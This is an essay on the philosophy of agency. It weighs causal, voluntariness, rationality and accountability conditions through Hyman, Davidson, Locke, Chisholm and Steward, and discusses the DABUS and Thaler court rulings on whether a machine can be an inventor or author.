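# What Makes Something an Agent: Voluntariness, Rationality, Accountability and Causation

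## Four views of what makes something an agent

In philosophy, an agent is a being or system with the capacity to act. People are the standard example. A stone is the usual example of a non-agent because, although it can crack or get wet, most philosophers would say that these things merely happen to it. They disagree about many cases in between, such as dogs, ants, companies, thermostats and computer programs, because they have different ideas of what the capacity to act requires.

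Philosophers usually introduce the problem by contrasting two arm movements. A student raises her arm in class. Another student has fallen asleep at his desk, a friend tickles him, and his arm goes up. The two arms may follow the same path, yet only the first student did anything. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in his *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953 after his death, put the problem as a subtraction. If we start with someone raising an arm and take away the arm's upward movement, he asked, what is left over? On a common reading, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, he was asking what extra ingredient is present when someone raises an arm and absent when a tickle moves it. Early modern philosophers had already proposed that it was a desire or an act of will. Some philosophers reject the subtraction itself. John Hyman, in *Three Fallacies about Action*, argues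 that to raise an arm is to cause it to rise, and that causing a motion cannot be that same motion with something added.

Luca Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, draws the line more widely, between doings and mere happenings. Being knocked over by a gust of wind is a happening, and getting up again is a doing. We sort events this way before deciding how to respond to them. Ferrero points out that it would be a mistake to try to avoid a chasing dog as if it were a flying ball. The difference is harder to define. Defining agency as the capacity to do things explains almost nothing, and defining it as the capacity to make things happen would count vinegar as an agent, because vinegar makes milk curdle. Philosophers have therefore looked for more specific conditions, and four of them dominate the debate.

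### The four conditions

The causal condition is that an agent must bring about change. Hyman defends it, holding that to act is simply to cause some kind of change, so the wind acts when it bends a branch, and soap is literally a cleansing agent. A stronger form of the condition requires the agent to initiate the change, not only pass it on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports wide agreement that agency involves initiation, but a long controversy over what initiation consists in.

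According to the voluntariness condition, an agent must be able to act voluntarily, that is, by choice and not from compulsion or ignorance. John Stuart Mill made the stronger claim that every action includes a volition, or act of will. He wrote that an action is "the state of mind called a volition, followed by an effect". Hyman, who quotes Mill in order to disagree with him, finds the same assumption in Hobbes, Locke and Hume. Hyman's own rough account of the voluntary does not mention choice. As the review of *Action, Knowledge, and Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports it, we do something voluntarily if and only if we do not do it out of ignorance or compulsion. Read literally and applied to machines, this account would make a thermostat's switching voluntary, because a thermostat has no beliefs to be mistaken in and nobody can threaten it.

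The rationality condition is that an agent must be able to act for reasons. Its best-known defender is the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that a reason combines a desire with a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Davidson added that the desire and the belief cause the visit, and this causal claim became the core of what philosophers call the standard theory of action.

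Under the accountability condition, an agent must be something that others can properly call to answer for what it does. The idea draws on P. F. Strawson's distinction between the participant stance, in which we expect explanations and apologies from each other, and the objective stance, in which we treat another person as something to manage. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, describes a talk in which Alexis Morin-Martel used this distinction to argue that ordinary social life depends on treating others as answerable agents. His claim is about how people deal with one another, so it would take a further argument to show that something must be answerable to be an agent at all.

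The table lists first-glance verdicts on whether a person, a dog, a thermostat and a language model (a neural network trained to continue text) are agents.

| Condition | Person | Dog | Thermostat | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal: brings about change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causal, stronger form: initiates change | Yes | Probably | Doubtful | In dispute |
| Voluntariness | Yes | Probably | No | In dispute |
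| Rationality | Yes | In dispute | No, on most views | In dispute |
| Accountability | Yes | No | No | Probably not |

The first row is easy, since a thermostat switches the heating on and a language model changes what is on a screen. The fourth is harder because philosophers disagree about what can have the beliefs and desires that acting for reasons requires. Davidson thought that only human beings have them, because having them takes linguistic competence. Other philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, ascribe them to an animal if that best explains its behaviour. Daniel Dennett goes further and ascribes them to anything whose behaviour this helps to predict, which could change even the thermostat's "no" to a "yes". *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) draws a more modest conclusion from Dennett, that treating a thermostat as if it had beliefs and desires can be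 a useful abstraction even if it may not literally have any.

Opinions differ most about language models, which write by repeatedly drawing the next piece of text from a set of weighted possibilities. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that randomness in the draw does not amount to choice, that reasons do not guide the output, and that the model does not own what it produces as a commitment. At the symposium, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi likewise denied that current models have beliefs, desires or intentions. Dennett's approach, however, leaves no obvious obstacle to ascribing these states to them. The models' fluency does not settle the matter, because Davidson made language a requirement for belief, and meeting one requirement may not be enough.

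### What a counterexample can refute

More generally, philosophers use conditions like these to make three different claims that are easy to confuse. Let F be any feature, such as the ability to act for reasons.

1. F is *necessary* for agency: nothing without F is an agent. One clear agent that lacks F refutes this.
2. F is *sufficient* for agency: everything with F is an agent. One clear non-agent that has F refutes this.
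3. F is *constitutive* of agency: having F is what being an agent consists in.

The dog that chases you in Ferrero's example is doing something, and it may even have reasons, but it is not aware of them as reasons and nobody could ask it to justify itself. If the dog is an agent, answerability is not necessary for agency. The vinegar example counts against the claim that causing change is sufficient for agency, because vinegar causes change but few people would call it an agent in the sense that interests Ferrero.

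The constitutive claim is harder to test. It implies the other two, so a counterexample to either refutes it, but it can also be false when there are no counterexamples. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, yet having equal angles does not consist in having equal sides. Suppose, similarly, that the beings able to act for reasons were exactly the beings that others can call to answer. We would still not know whether they are answerable because they act for reasons, or whether acting for reasons is at bottom a matter of being ready to answer. To decide that, we would need an argument about which explains the other.

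On Davidson's view, unintentional action derives from intentional action. If you turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar you did not know about, alerting the burglar is something you did, although not intentionally. Davidson counts it as your action because the same event was intentional under another description, "turning on the light".

The four views could all be true if each states only a necessary condition for agency. They conflict when someone claims that one of these conditions is all agency requires, or that one of them is not needed.

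Another weakness of counterexamples is that they work only if both sides agree about the example. Ferrero takes the vinegar to show that "making things happen" is too broad a description of agency. Hyman would accept the vinegar as an agent and keep the definition. He calls it "absurdly provincial" to confine agency to human beings, and he sees no evidence that philosophers gain any intellectual advantage by narrowing the word. Ferrero's example of the dog and the ball seems to show such an advantage, since we have to predict and explain the two in different ways. But it supports limiting agency to things that pursue goals, a much wider group than human beings.

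### What a being can do, and what it did this time

A condition for agency may apply to a being or to a single thing it does. Ferrero treats agency as a capacity, which a person keeps even while unconscious. If a spasm moves my arm, I am not the agent of that movement, but I am still an agent in the sense that I am the kind of thing that can act. Hyman uses "agent" only for a role in a particular act. A boxer is the agent of a punch he lands, but when he is punched he is the patient, the one who undergoes the change.

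A single act that isn't voluntary would refute Mill's definition, because the definition covers every act. Hyman's example is pulling a blanket across himself in his sleep, which he says is an action of his but not a voluntary one. Mill's defenders could deny that the sleeper acts, and the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews has a similar doubt about murmuring in one's sleep. Even if Hyman is right, his example doesn't refute the voluntariness condition, which only requires an agent to be *able* to act voluntarily, as the sleeper can once he wakes up. To refute that condition, we would need an agent that can never act voluntarily.

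A person can do one thing voluntarily and another not voluntarily at the same moment. Someone who walks across a garden and treads on an ant takes the step voluntarily, but does not kill the ant voluntarily, because he does not know he is killing it.

The same holds for accountability. People often excuse one another, and Ferrero describes an excuse as a special dispensation from the default expectation that people will answer for what they do. Others can still ask a person with a good excuse for one act to answer for the next.

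### Moral agents, software agents and legal agents

A moral agent is an agent that can be morally responsible, meaning that it can deserve praise or blame for what it did. On most views, some agents, such as dogs, are not moral agents. Anyone who accepts the accountability condition has to give up most of this distinction between agents and moral agents, though perhaps not all of it, since we can ask a chess player to answer for a careless move without thinking that the move deserves moral blame.

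Keshet's central claim is that moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency" and that language models lack it. One could accept this and still count a language model as a more modest kind of agent, like the dog. Keshet needs his separate claims about choice and reasons to rule that out. In *Intentional agency*, Lilian O'Brien suggests that we easily confuse the question of whether something is an agent with the question of whether it is morally responsible because the intentional agents we think about are usually also persons or moral agents, and we notice those features most.

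Computer scientists use "agent" as a technical term but define it differently. In the most basic sense, according to *Validity Is What You Need* (2025), anything that does anything is an agent. It needs only sensors, actuators and a decision process between them, which can be a pure reflex, so a thermostat qualifies. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in a leading artificial intelligence textbook, expect an agent to operate autonomously, perceive its environment, persist over time, adapt to change and pursue goals. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes a language model, which keeps no memory between prompts, from an agent, which runs such a model in a continuing loop of perception, reasoning and action.

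Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposes three minimum requirements for an agent. It must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep some representation of its surroundings between interactions. A basic chatbot does not meet these requirements. Systems that do can still be more or less agent-like, and Bent places them along five dimensions, including autonomy. Bent calls the degree "agenticness" and deliberately leaves "agency" to the philosophers. That is sensible, because calling a program an agent does not establish whether it chooses or is accountable for what it does. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) gives software engineers a similar warning.

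In law, an agent is someone who acts for somebody else, the principal. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when both sides consent to the agent acting for the principal under the principal's control. *Agent and Principal*, a definition from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal court, likewise requires a right of control and an agreement, which may be unspoken. A hermit who never acts for anyone else is an agent in the philosophical sense but not in the legal one. According to a law textbook by Kleinberger (2011), organisations can be legal agents, but machines and computer programs cannot, even when they serve as intermediaries. A program that books holidays may therefore count as an agent in engineering but not in law, and philosophers still disagree about whether it is one.

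Some legal scholars want to bring these uses together and treat software agents as human agents, but Desai and Riedl (2026) advise against this in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They use the law of agency to specify which harms to avoid and which goals to meet, and look to software engineering for ways to do so, because they see no point in trying to steer a program with the incentives and penalties that work on a human agent.

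Ordinary adults meet all four philosophical conditions, so we cannot learn from them which conditions agency requires. We therefore chose the eight cases below, in each of which some of the conditions hold while others fail or are in dispute. Four come from outside computing and four involve machines.

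## Sunlight melting butter: agency as causing change

The sun can melt butter left on a kitchen table, and Paul can melt butter in a pan. Hyman counts both the sun and Paul as agents because both cause butter to melt, though most philosophers would call only Paul an agent. He also counts a heart that pumps blood and wasps that build a nest as agents, because they too cause change.

Hyman goes further than the causal condition. He thinks causing change is sufficient for acting as well as necessary, and that acting consists in it. He wants to show how several equally abstract ideas fit together, and does not claim that causation and change are simpler ideas from which we could build the idea of action. Paul has an active power, the ability to melt butter, and the butter has a passive power, the liability to melt. When Paul uses his power, the event is the butter's melting, and his action is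 his causing of that event.

The definition leaves out some things that people ordinarily count as actions. A diver who holds her breath prevents a movement in her body. Hyman does not count this as action, even if she does it on purpose, because preventing a change is causing it not to occur. He also sets aside the question whether running through a tune in one's head is an action. He admits that he is simplifying, but his definition has the odd result that the sun acts when it melts butter while the diver does not act when she holds her breath. Her case is some evidence that a person can act without causing change, but it is not evidence against the causal condition on agents, since she can cause changes at other times.

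### One meaning for "melt"

Hyman's evidence comes from verbs such as "melt" and "open", which can be used with or without an object. Butter melts, and Paul melts butter; a door opens, and Paul opens it. With an object, the verb means to cause the change it describes without one, so to melt butter is to cause it to melt. Linguists call this pattern the causative alternation.

He then varies the subject of the verb. "Grind" means the same thing whether a cook grinds meat or a bird's gizzard grinds seeds. "Bend" means the same thing whether a blacksmith or the wind does the bending, and "build" means the same thing whether Paul builds his shed or the wasps build their nest. He bases the following argument on these examples.

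1. If acting necessarily involved thought or intention, the verbs we use to report actions would include thought or intention in their meaning.
2. Those verbs would then need a second meaning when we used them of wasps, gizzards and the wind.
3. They have no second meaning.
4. So acting does not necessarily involve thought or intention.

Hyman accepts that when we hear that Paul built a shed, we assume he knew what he was doing, and that we don't assume this about wasps. But he attributes the assumption to what we know about people, not to the meaning of "built". Similarly, if we hear that the Pope walked across St Peter's Square, we assume he was wearing clothes. We don't assume this about a cat that walked across a garden, yet "walked" means the same in both cases. Some verbs, such as "murder", do include a state of mind, which is why a shark can kill but cannot murder.

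The examples show convincingly that "build" does not mean "build intentionally". The first premise is weaker, because a follower of Davidson could agree that "melt" always means "cause to melt" and add that only some causings are actions, depending on what else is true of whatever does the causing. A postman and a river can both carry a letter to the next village, and "carry" means the same in both cases even though only the postman is delivering it.

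Linguists who study these verbs recognise different kinds of subject. *Transitives with inchoative semantics* (Martin, Schäfer and Pinon, 2024) distinguishes "agent" from "causer" subjects, but it also refers to inanimate agents, so the distinction is not simply between living and lifeless things. A verb can therefore keep one meaning while its subjects play different roles, so Hyman needs more than the verbs to show that the sun's role is the same as Paul's.

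### Moving one's own hand

Some philosophers deny that moving something always means causing it to move. If a woman lifts her left hand with her right, or with a machine, she causes her left hand to move. If she just moves it, "she caused her hand to move" sounds wrong. If it is also false, Hyman's definition fails for the simplest human actions, which are also the ones philosophers have discussed most.

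Hyman answers with a point from the philosopher of language Paul Grice, that a remark can be misleading and still be true. If we know a man has finished his dinner, we would not normally say he has begun it, because listeners would think he was still eating. But it would be true that he has begun it. Similarly, "she caused her hand to move" suggests that she used some roundabout method, since otherwise we would have said "she moved her hand", but it can be true even if she used no such method.

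Grice's point removes the objection but doesn't show that the definition is right. Hyman supports the definition on the grounds that there is no other plausible account of what "move" means, or of how "she moved her hand" is related to "her hand moved". He would even let his opponents reserve "cause" for the roundabout cases and use "bring about" for all cases, since he thinks this would change only the terminology.

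A hired killing raises a similar difficulty. A man who hires an assassin causes his victim's death, so on Hyman's definition he kills the victim, although we would normally say that the assassin did. Hyman replies that ordinary usage is looser than this objection assumes. We say that Louis XIV built Versailles, and if the difference matters, we add that he did not build it personally.

The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben revived the objection in 2018. In his version, as Bianchi (2024) reports it in *Causers, Causes, and Doers*, a businesswoman hires a hitman to kill her enemy. Both of them cause the death, but only the hitman does the killing, so doing something must be more than causing its result. Bianchi defends the causal view by distinguishing causers from causes. On the theories of causation that Ruben uses, almost anything that contributed to the death is a cause of it, including the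 manufacturer of the gun and the gravity that acted on the bullet. A causer has to produce the change, by pushing, cutting, burning or the like. Each kind of action also requires producing the change in a particular way, so kicking a ball and throwing it are different actions even if they send it along the same path.

The sun still counts as an agent under this narrower definition, because it heats the butter. Whoever opened the curtains is only a cause of the melting. The businesswoman no longer counts as a killer, which seems right, but the definition is now less simple, since we need to know what counts as producing a change.

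Bianchi also says that production takes time and can slow down or stop. This may help with a doubt that Hornsby (2018) raises in *Acts according to Hyman* about whether Hyman's conception of acts fits the progressive tense, as in "Paul is building a shed". The difficulty might be that if Paul gives up halfway, there is no shed for him to have caused, yet he was building one. If causing is a process, we can say that he was in the middle of it when he stopped.

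### Locke's billiard balls

In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke gave a reason for denying that the sun or any other lifeless body acts. He defined action as producing a change, and he thought we never see one body produce motion in another when they collide. If a billiard ball rolling at two metres per second hits an identical stationary ball head-on in an ideal collision, the first ball stops and the second moves off at the same speed. Locke concluded that the first ball had only passed its motion on, since it "loses in itself so much, as the other received".

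Locke therefore thought that our idea of active power comes instead from our own ability to move our limbs "barely by a thought of the mind". As Hyman reads him, it follows that all action, strictly speaking, is voluntary.

Hyman replies that the distinction between producing motion and transferring it makes no sense. Parents produce children, whereas a bus driver transfers them from a school to a playing field, and we can check that the children who get off are the ones who got on. We cannot make the same check on motion, because motion does not come in separate units that could pass from one ball to another. Nothing could settle whether the second ball has acquired the first ball's old motion or an equal amount of new motion.

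Locke could still reply that the second ball gains only as much motion as the first loses, so the total stays the same. But if motion is produced only when the total increases, then producing motion would break the conservation laws of physics, and people cannot break those laws any more than billiard balls can. Raising the centre of a four-kilogram arm by thirty centimetres takes about twelve joules of energy, which the muscles get from food. By Locke's standard, every human action would have to be a miracle. Hyman concludes that the argument, if sound, would remove action from the natural world altogether rather than confine it to minds.

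He adds that we do distinguish between creating wealth and transferring it. An entrepreneur creates wealth, while a rich man who leaves money to his son only transfers it. We can draw the distinction because economics has no conservation laws.

Hyman traces Locke's mistake to two ideas. The first, which Descartes, Malebranche and Hobbes accepted, was that matter is inert. The second was that human beings are not wholly part of nature, which allowed philosophers who had denied that bodies act to go on believing that minds do.

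I think this refutes measuring action by the quantity of motion. But a follower of Locke could drop that measure and say that an agent starts a change, whereas a billiard ball only passes one on. A person can start something without adding energy to the universe, so the conservation laws don't count against this stronger form of the causal condition.

### Four dimensions of human agency

Hyman developed his view in his 2015 book, *Action, Knowledge, and Will*, whose main thesis is that human agency has four irreducibly different dimensions, each with its own family of concepts. The right-hand column gives an example question for each dimension.

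| Dimension | Main concepts | A question about Paul and the butter |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Agent, power, causation | Did Paul cause the butter to melt? |
| Psychological | Desire, aim, intention | Was he trying to melt it? |
| Intellectual | Reason, knowledge, belief | Did he know the pan was hot? |
| Ethical | Voluntariness, choice | Did he choose to, or did someone force him? |

The answers can differ. Paul may cause the butter to melt by accidentally knocking it into a hot pan, without trying to melt it. If he melts it because someone is threatening him, Hyman would say that he did it intentionally but perhaps not voluntarily. In his review of the book for the online law journal Jotwell, Dennis Patterson emphasises that Hyman treats voluntariness as an ethical rather than a psychological notion.

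Hyman (2018) writes in *Replies to My Critics* that the traditional idea of a will combined these dimensions, and that philosophers then confused very different problems about agency or assumed that one solution would do for all of them. This challenges the search for a single essence of human agency. A review in the *Philosophical Quarterly* (2017) describes the traditional question as whether to give a physical, psychological, intellectual or ethical account of human action. According to the reviewer, Hyman instead asks how to distinguish the four. If he is right, the causal, voluntariness and rationality conditions need not be rival answers to one question. The rationality condition itself covers two dimensions, since a reason in Davidson's sense combines a desire with a belief.

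Accountability is not one of the four dimensions. The ethical dimension comes closest, because whether someone acted by choice affects whether we should excuse him, but it does not determine whether he is the kind of being others can hold to account. Hyman says that the social and political dimensions of agency are just as important, and that he chose these four because the idea of an individual's will had combined them. The omission therefore doesn't show that accountability is irrelevant to agency. It might belong to the social dimension, since answering for something usually means answering to someone.

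The same reviewer argues that Hyman's own argument undermines his positive proposal. The two at least appear to conflict, because if agency has four dimensions and none reduces to another, it is strange to say that acting is simply causing change, which belongs only to the physical dimension. Hyman can answer that the four are dimensions of *human* agency, while his definition covers action in general, including that of the sun, whose agency has only the physical dimension.

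### Has Hyman changed the subject?

Many philosophers will feel that Hyman has answered a different question from the one they asked. In a chapter called *Agency*, David Weissman accepts that fire and wind control things, but he thinks agency implies intention, inhibition, and credit or blame, which he says their actions lack. *Agents and their Actions* (Alvarez and Hyman, 1998) describes a common view that lifeless things perform only "ersatz" actions.

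Bianchi concedes part of the charge. "Action" has an unrestricted sense, which covers the sun, and several restricted senses, which philosophers introduce for particular purposes, such as picking out the changes for which we are morally responsible. The causal definition is about the unrestricted sense. Some of the disagreement is therefore merely verbal, but not all of it. Hyman points out that philosophers who say that only human beings act think the sun really does not act, and do not think they are using the word in a special technical sense.

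A better reply from Hyman's defenders is that we should define action in general before asking what is distinctive about human action. Bianchi (2025), in *On Action and Integration*, argues that philosophers who skip the first step conflate two problems. In stating the problem of action, Harry Frankfurt famously contrasted what an agent does with what merely happens to him, then restated this as a contrast between the movements he makes and those that occur without his making them. If a drop of acid burns my skin, the burn happens *to* me. If my bone marrow produces blood cells, this happens *in* me, and I neither do it nor undergo it in the way I undergo the burn. The causal definition explains the acid case, because the acid causes the change and I undergo it, but it does not explain the bone marrow case, where my marrow causes a change, and so acts, although I do not.

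Hyman deals with the bone marrow separately, by proposing that a movement is the action of a whole person only if it results from the person's cognitive and motor systems working together. Walking meets this condition, unlike a heartbeat. The condition requires little or no intention, and he uses it to count ducking to avoid a blow, or smiling with pleasure, as things a person does. He compares the person to a university, which can award degrees although none of its offices or professors can do so alone.

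The causal definition only partly explains the example of the two students. Hyman answers Wittgenstein's question by saying that what is left over is the fact that I caused my arm to rise. But when a tickle makes the sleeping student's arm go up, his own muscles lift it, so something in him is acting. To explain why the student himself is not acting, Hyman also needs the claim about integration.

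Bianchi objects to that claim because a completely paralysed person could still do a sum in her head, apparently without any help from her motor system. The test would also count becoming afraid of a snake as something a person does, since her cognitive and motor systems work together to produce the fear, but becoming afraid is something she undergoes. Bianchi would instead ask whether the other systems were being coordinated by the executive system, a set of control processes that hold information in mind, suppress distractions and switch between tasks. Many of these processes are unconscious, so Bianchi does not think that this brings back the will under another name. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspects that Hyman dismissed intention too quickly. The reviewer suggests that even in an animal such as a spider, we might only need to find a state that plays the role of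 an intention, whether or not the animal represents it as one.

It is therefore fair to say that Hyman's definition of action changes the subject, but not that his theory as a whole does. The definition covers what Paul has in common with the sun, while most philosophers wanted to know what distinguishes Paul from his own heart. Hyman answers that question with a view about integration, which is as disputable as the views about intention he wants to replace.

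### A pump is already an agent

If a heart acts when it pumps blood, then an electric pump acts when it lifts water out of a cellar, and a language model acts when it fills a screen with text. We can know this without knowing how the pump or the model works inside, so on Hyman's view, whether a machine is an agent is too easy a question to be worth much argument.

The answer also leaves open whether the thing has a mind or is to blame. Someone who infers that a program must want something because engineers call it an agent has moved from the physical dimension to the psychological one without evidence. On this view, it is equally a mistake to argue that a program cannot be an agent because it has no mind. If a pump runs too long and floods the neighbour's garden, the pump caused the flood, but to find out whether anyone is to blame, we would ask who set it running and what they knew.

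Hyman's test for the action of a whole is harder to apply to machines. In a pump with a float switch, for example, the switch starts the motor when the water rises. The parts work together, and Bianchi says that Hyman's model is meant to cover artefacts as well as organisms. But according to Bianchi, Hyman takes integration in a human being to be an interaction whose function is to serve the ends of the whole organism. The float switch serves the ends of the householder, who wants a dry cellar. Whether any machine has ends of its own is a further question, and the amount of water a pump can move is not evidence either way.

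## A machine named as inventor: agency as starting something

From 2018, Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, filed patent applications in several countries for products such as a food container with a fractal wall. He said that his program DABUS had devised them without him. If he was right, DABUS started something, as the stronger form of the causal condition requires of an agent. A pump that drains a cellar does not meet this condition, because it only passes on a change that a person began.

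### Whom the law accepts as an inventor

On his American applications, Thaler wrote in the space for the inventor's last name that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. The law requires a sworn statement from the inventor, so he supplied one on DABUS's behalf, along with a document in which DABUS supposedly assigned its rights to him. The patent office refused the applications, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The court decided the case without considering "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention. It relied on the Patent Act, in which Congress defined an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being, and used "himself or herself" without adding "itself".

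The same court had already ruled that companies and sovereign states cannot be inventors. Many philosophers think companies can act, so failing this legal test is weak evidence that something is not an agent.

The UK Supreme Court, in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), also held that an inventor must be a human being. Thaler had separately argued that he was entitled to whatever DABUS invented because he owned DABUS, much as the owner of a tree owns its fruit. The court replied that such a rule could not apply to an invention, because an invention is not a tangible thing.

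Lord Kitchin, who gave the judgment, stressed that the appeal was narrow. NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023) quotes him as saying that the appeal did not concern whether machine-generated advances should be patentable, or whether "inventor" should have a wider meaning. According to Gowling WLG's *Patent applications must identify human inventors*, he also said that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor himself, using DABUS as a tool.

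In Germany, Thaler did make a claim of that kind, as the last of four requests. The Federal Court of Justice ruled on each request in *DABUS* (2024).

| What Thaler asked to file | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| DABUS as the inventor | No, because only a human being can be an inventor |
| No inventor at all | No, because the law requires one even if a program helped to find the invention |
| Thaler as the inventor, with a sentence elsewhere stating that DABUS created the invention | No, because this leaves it unclear who the inventor is |
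| Thaler as the inventor, with a note that he prompted DABUS to generate the invention | Yes, because the note presents DABUS only as a means he used |

The German judges came closest to discussing how the container came about. They held that a person can be the inventor if his contribution significantly influenced the result, even if a program contributed more. They left open whether owning or building the program is enough, or whether the person must train it, start the search or choose among its results. They added that, on current scientific knowledge, no system searches for inventions without human preparation or influence, but they based this on published literature, not on an examination of DABUS. The claim is also weaker than it sounds, because teachers prepare and influence every chemist, and a chemist may still discover something none of her teachers knew.

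No one has yet established in court whether DABUS originated anything. In the American and British cases, the patent offices did not dispute Thaler's account of the facts, so the courts did not test it and decided only whom an applicant may name as inventor. South Africa's patent office granted Thaler a patent with DABUS as the inventor, but it checks little beyond the formalities. In Canada, Thaler has appealed to the Federal Court, but that appeal also depends on the wording of a statute. Mondaq's *AI Inventor Coming to Canada?* expected a ruling in 2026.

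### A picture without a human author

Thaler brought a separate case about a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He applied to register its copyright in the United States, listing a program called the Creativity Machine as the author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), agreed that the author must be human. On 2 March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The justices gave no reasons, so their refusal leaves the ruling in force without endorsing it.

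The appeal judges had a harder task than the patent judges because the Copyright Act does not define "author". They pointed out that under the Act authors can own property, sign documents, die and leave heirs, but they didn't treat any one of these features as necessary. In the nineteenth century, for example, American law prevented many married women from owning copyrights in books they had written, yet those women were still authors. The judges concluded that the provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human.

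The judges wrote that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything" while explaining a clause that requires joint authors to intend to combine their work. This is a philosophical claim, and they offered no evidence about any particular machine. Thaler relied on a dictionary that defines an author as "one that originates or creates something", but the judges replied that a dictionary could not show how Congress had used the word.

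Thaler's account of his part in making the picture has varied. He first told the Copyright Office that the machine had made it autonomously. In the trial court he argued that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI", which the judges rejected as coming too late. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, later reported him as saying that he had neither prompted the system nor edited the image. The statements may be consistent if he directed the program while building it, but that would leave open whether directing a machine in advance makes its later products yours.

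To "originate" something can mean to have a new idea or to start an act, and a rule in German patent law helps to separate the two. Someone who contributes only on an inventor's instructions does not become a co-inventor. A laboratory assistant who mixes two chemicals because her employer told her to has therefore originated no part of the invention, but she has certainly acted. An agent doesn't need new ideas. The stronger causal condition requires the agent to start its own acts, and philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say what this involves.

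### The man, the hand, the staff and the stone

In his 1964 lecture *Human Freedom and the Self*, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm borrowed an example from Aristotle. A staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff, and a man moves the hand. The staff does not start the motion. But the hand moves because muscles contract, the muscles contract because of events in the brain, and those events have their own causes, which may go back to before the man was born.

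If earlier events made each of these events inevitable, it is hard to see what the man started. Supposing that one of the events in his brain had no cause doesn't help, because that event would merely have happened in him, like a twitch. Chisholm concluded that the man himself must cause something, probably an event in his brain, and that no earlier event causes him to do so. Philosophers call this agent causation. Chisholm compared each of us, when we act, to a prime mover unmoved, which is how Aristotle described God.

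Hyman also holds that Paul causes the butter to melt, but he says the same of the sun, and he allows the causing itself to have a cause. Chisholm's view is closer to that of the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. In his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), Reid argued that a being has the power to do something only if it also has the power not to do it. He thought such power requires a will, and that a will requires some understanding. A fire cannot refrain from burning dry straw, so it is not a cause in Reid's strict sense. Reid also denied that laws of nature are causes in this sense, comparing them to the rules of navigation, which cannot sail a ship. So for Reid, an agent that starts things must be able to act voluntarily.

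In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward defends a version of the idea that covers many animals. She holds that to act is to settle, at the time of acting, a matter that was still open. When a cat sits by an open door, the cat settles whether it goes out, when it goes, and which paw it moves first. But if determinism is true, the state of the world a thousand years ago, together with the laws of nature, already fixed which paw would move, and the cat had nothing left to settle. Steward concludes that determinism would rule out agency itself, not only free will.

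A thing doesn't settle an outcome just because the outcome is open. Whether a radium atom decays in the next minute may be open until it happens, but the atom doesn't settle it. Steward also requires an agent to have a body it can move, some kind of subjective point of view, and at least rudimentary states such as wanting and perceiving.

Steward's opponents can accept that agents settle things but deny that this requires openness. A judge settles a dispute even if everyone who knows her could have predicted the verdict, because the verdict depends on what she decides. Steward would reply that if events before the judge's birth fixed the decision, her deciding was only the last stage of a process that could not have gone otherwise. This is the main disagreement between the two sides. If Steward is right, a discovery in physics could show that no human or animal has ever done anything, which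 is a serious problem for her view. She accepts this because she thinks we have better evidence that animals act than that determinism is true. Christian List would avoid the problem by arguing that options can be open to an agent even in a deterministic physical world.

### Does agent causation explain anything?

Davidson objected in *Agency* (1971) that agent causation faces a dilemma. Suppose a man moves his finger without doing anything else in order to move it. If his causing of this action is a further event, that event either is an action or is not. If it is an action, he did do something else first, which contradicts the supposition. If it is not, we are trying to explain action by a kind of causing that is even more obscure than action itself. If his causing of the action is not a further event, then to say that he caused it is only to say that the action was his, which we already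 knew.

Chisholm had considered a similar complaint and replied that causation between events is no clearer. If a stone hits a window and the window breaks, we can ask what it adds to say that the impact caused the breaking. Philosophers have no agreed answer, yet most still believe that events cause other events. Like Reid, Chisholm suggested that we get the idea of causing from our own experience of acting and only later apply it to stones.

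This reply shows that agent causation may be real even if we cannot analyse it. But Davidson's objection still matters in doubtful cases. We can usually test the claim that an impact caused something by varying the impact and seeing whether the effect changes. Chisholm gives us no comparable way to tell whether a being caused an event or events inside that being did, so if someone claims that a spider or a program is an agent-cause, we don't know what to look for.

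In a 1934 lecture, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad raised a difficulty about time. Suppose that Paul reaches for a pan at 9.17. If the whole cause was Paul himself, and not any event in him, nothing about the cause explains why he reached at 9.17, since he also existed at nine o'clock and at half past. An event can help to explain when its effect happens because the event itself happens at a particular time.

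Timothy O'Connor's answer in *Persons and Causes* (2000) is that Paul's reasons explain the timing. Paul became hungry at quarter past nine, which gave him a reason to reach for the pan but did not make him do it. A critic will ask why we shouldn't just say, as Davidson would, that Paul's hunger and beliefs caused him to reach. O'Connor can reply that they left open whether Paul would reach for the pan, and that Paul settled it.

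Another answer is that Broad demanded too much. On the usual interpretation of quantum physics, nothing explains why a radium atom decays at one moment rather than an hour later, but we still attribute the decay to the atom. This makes it easier to believe that a persisting thing can cause an event at a particular time. But a radium atom has no control over when it decays, and control is what the defenders of agent causation hoped to explain, so they still have to say what Paul has that the atom lacks.

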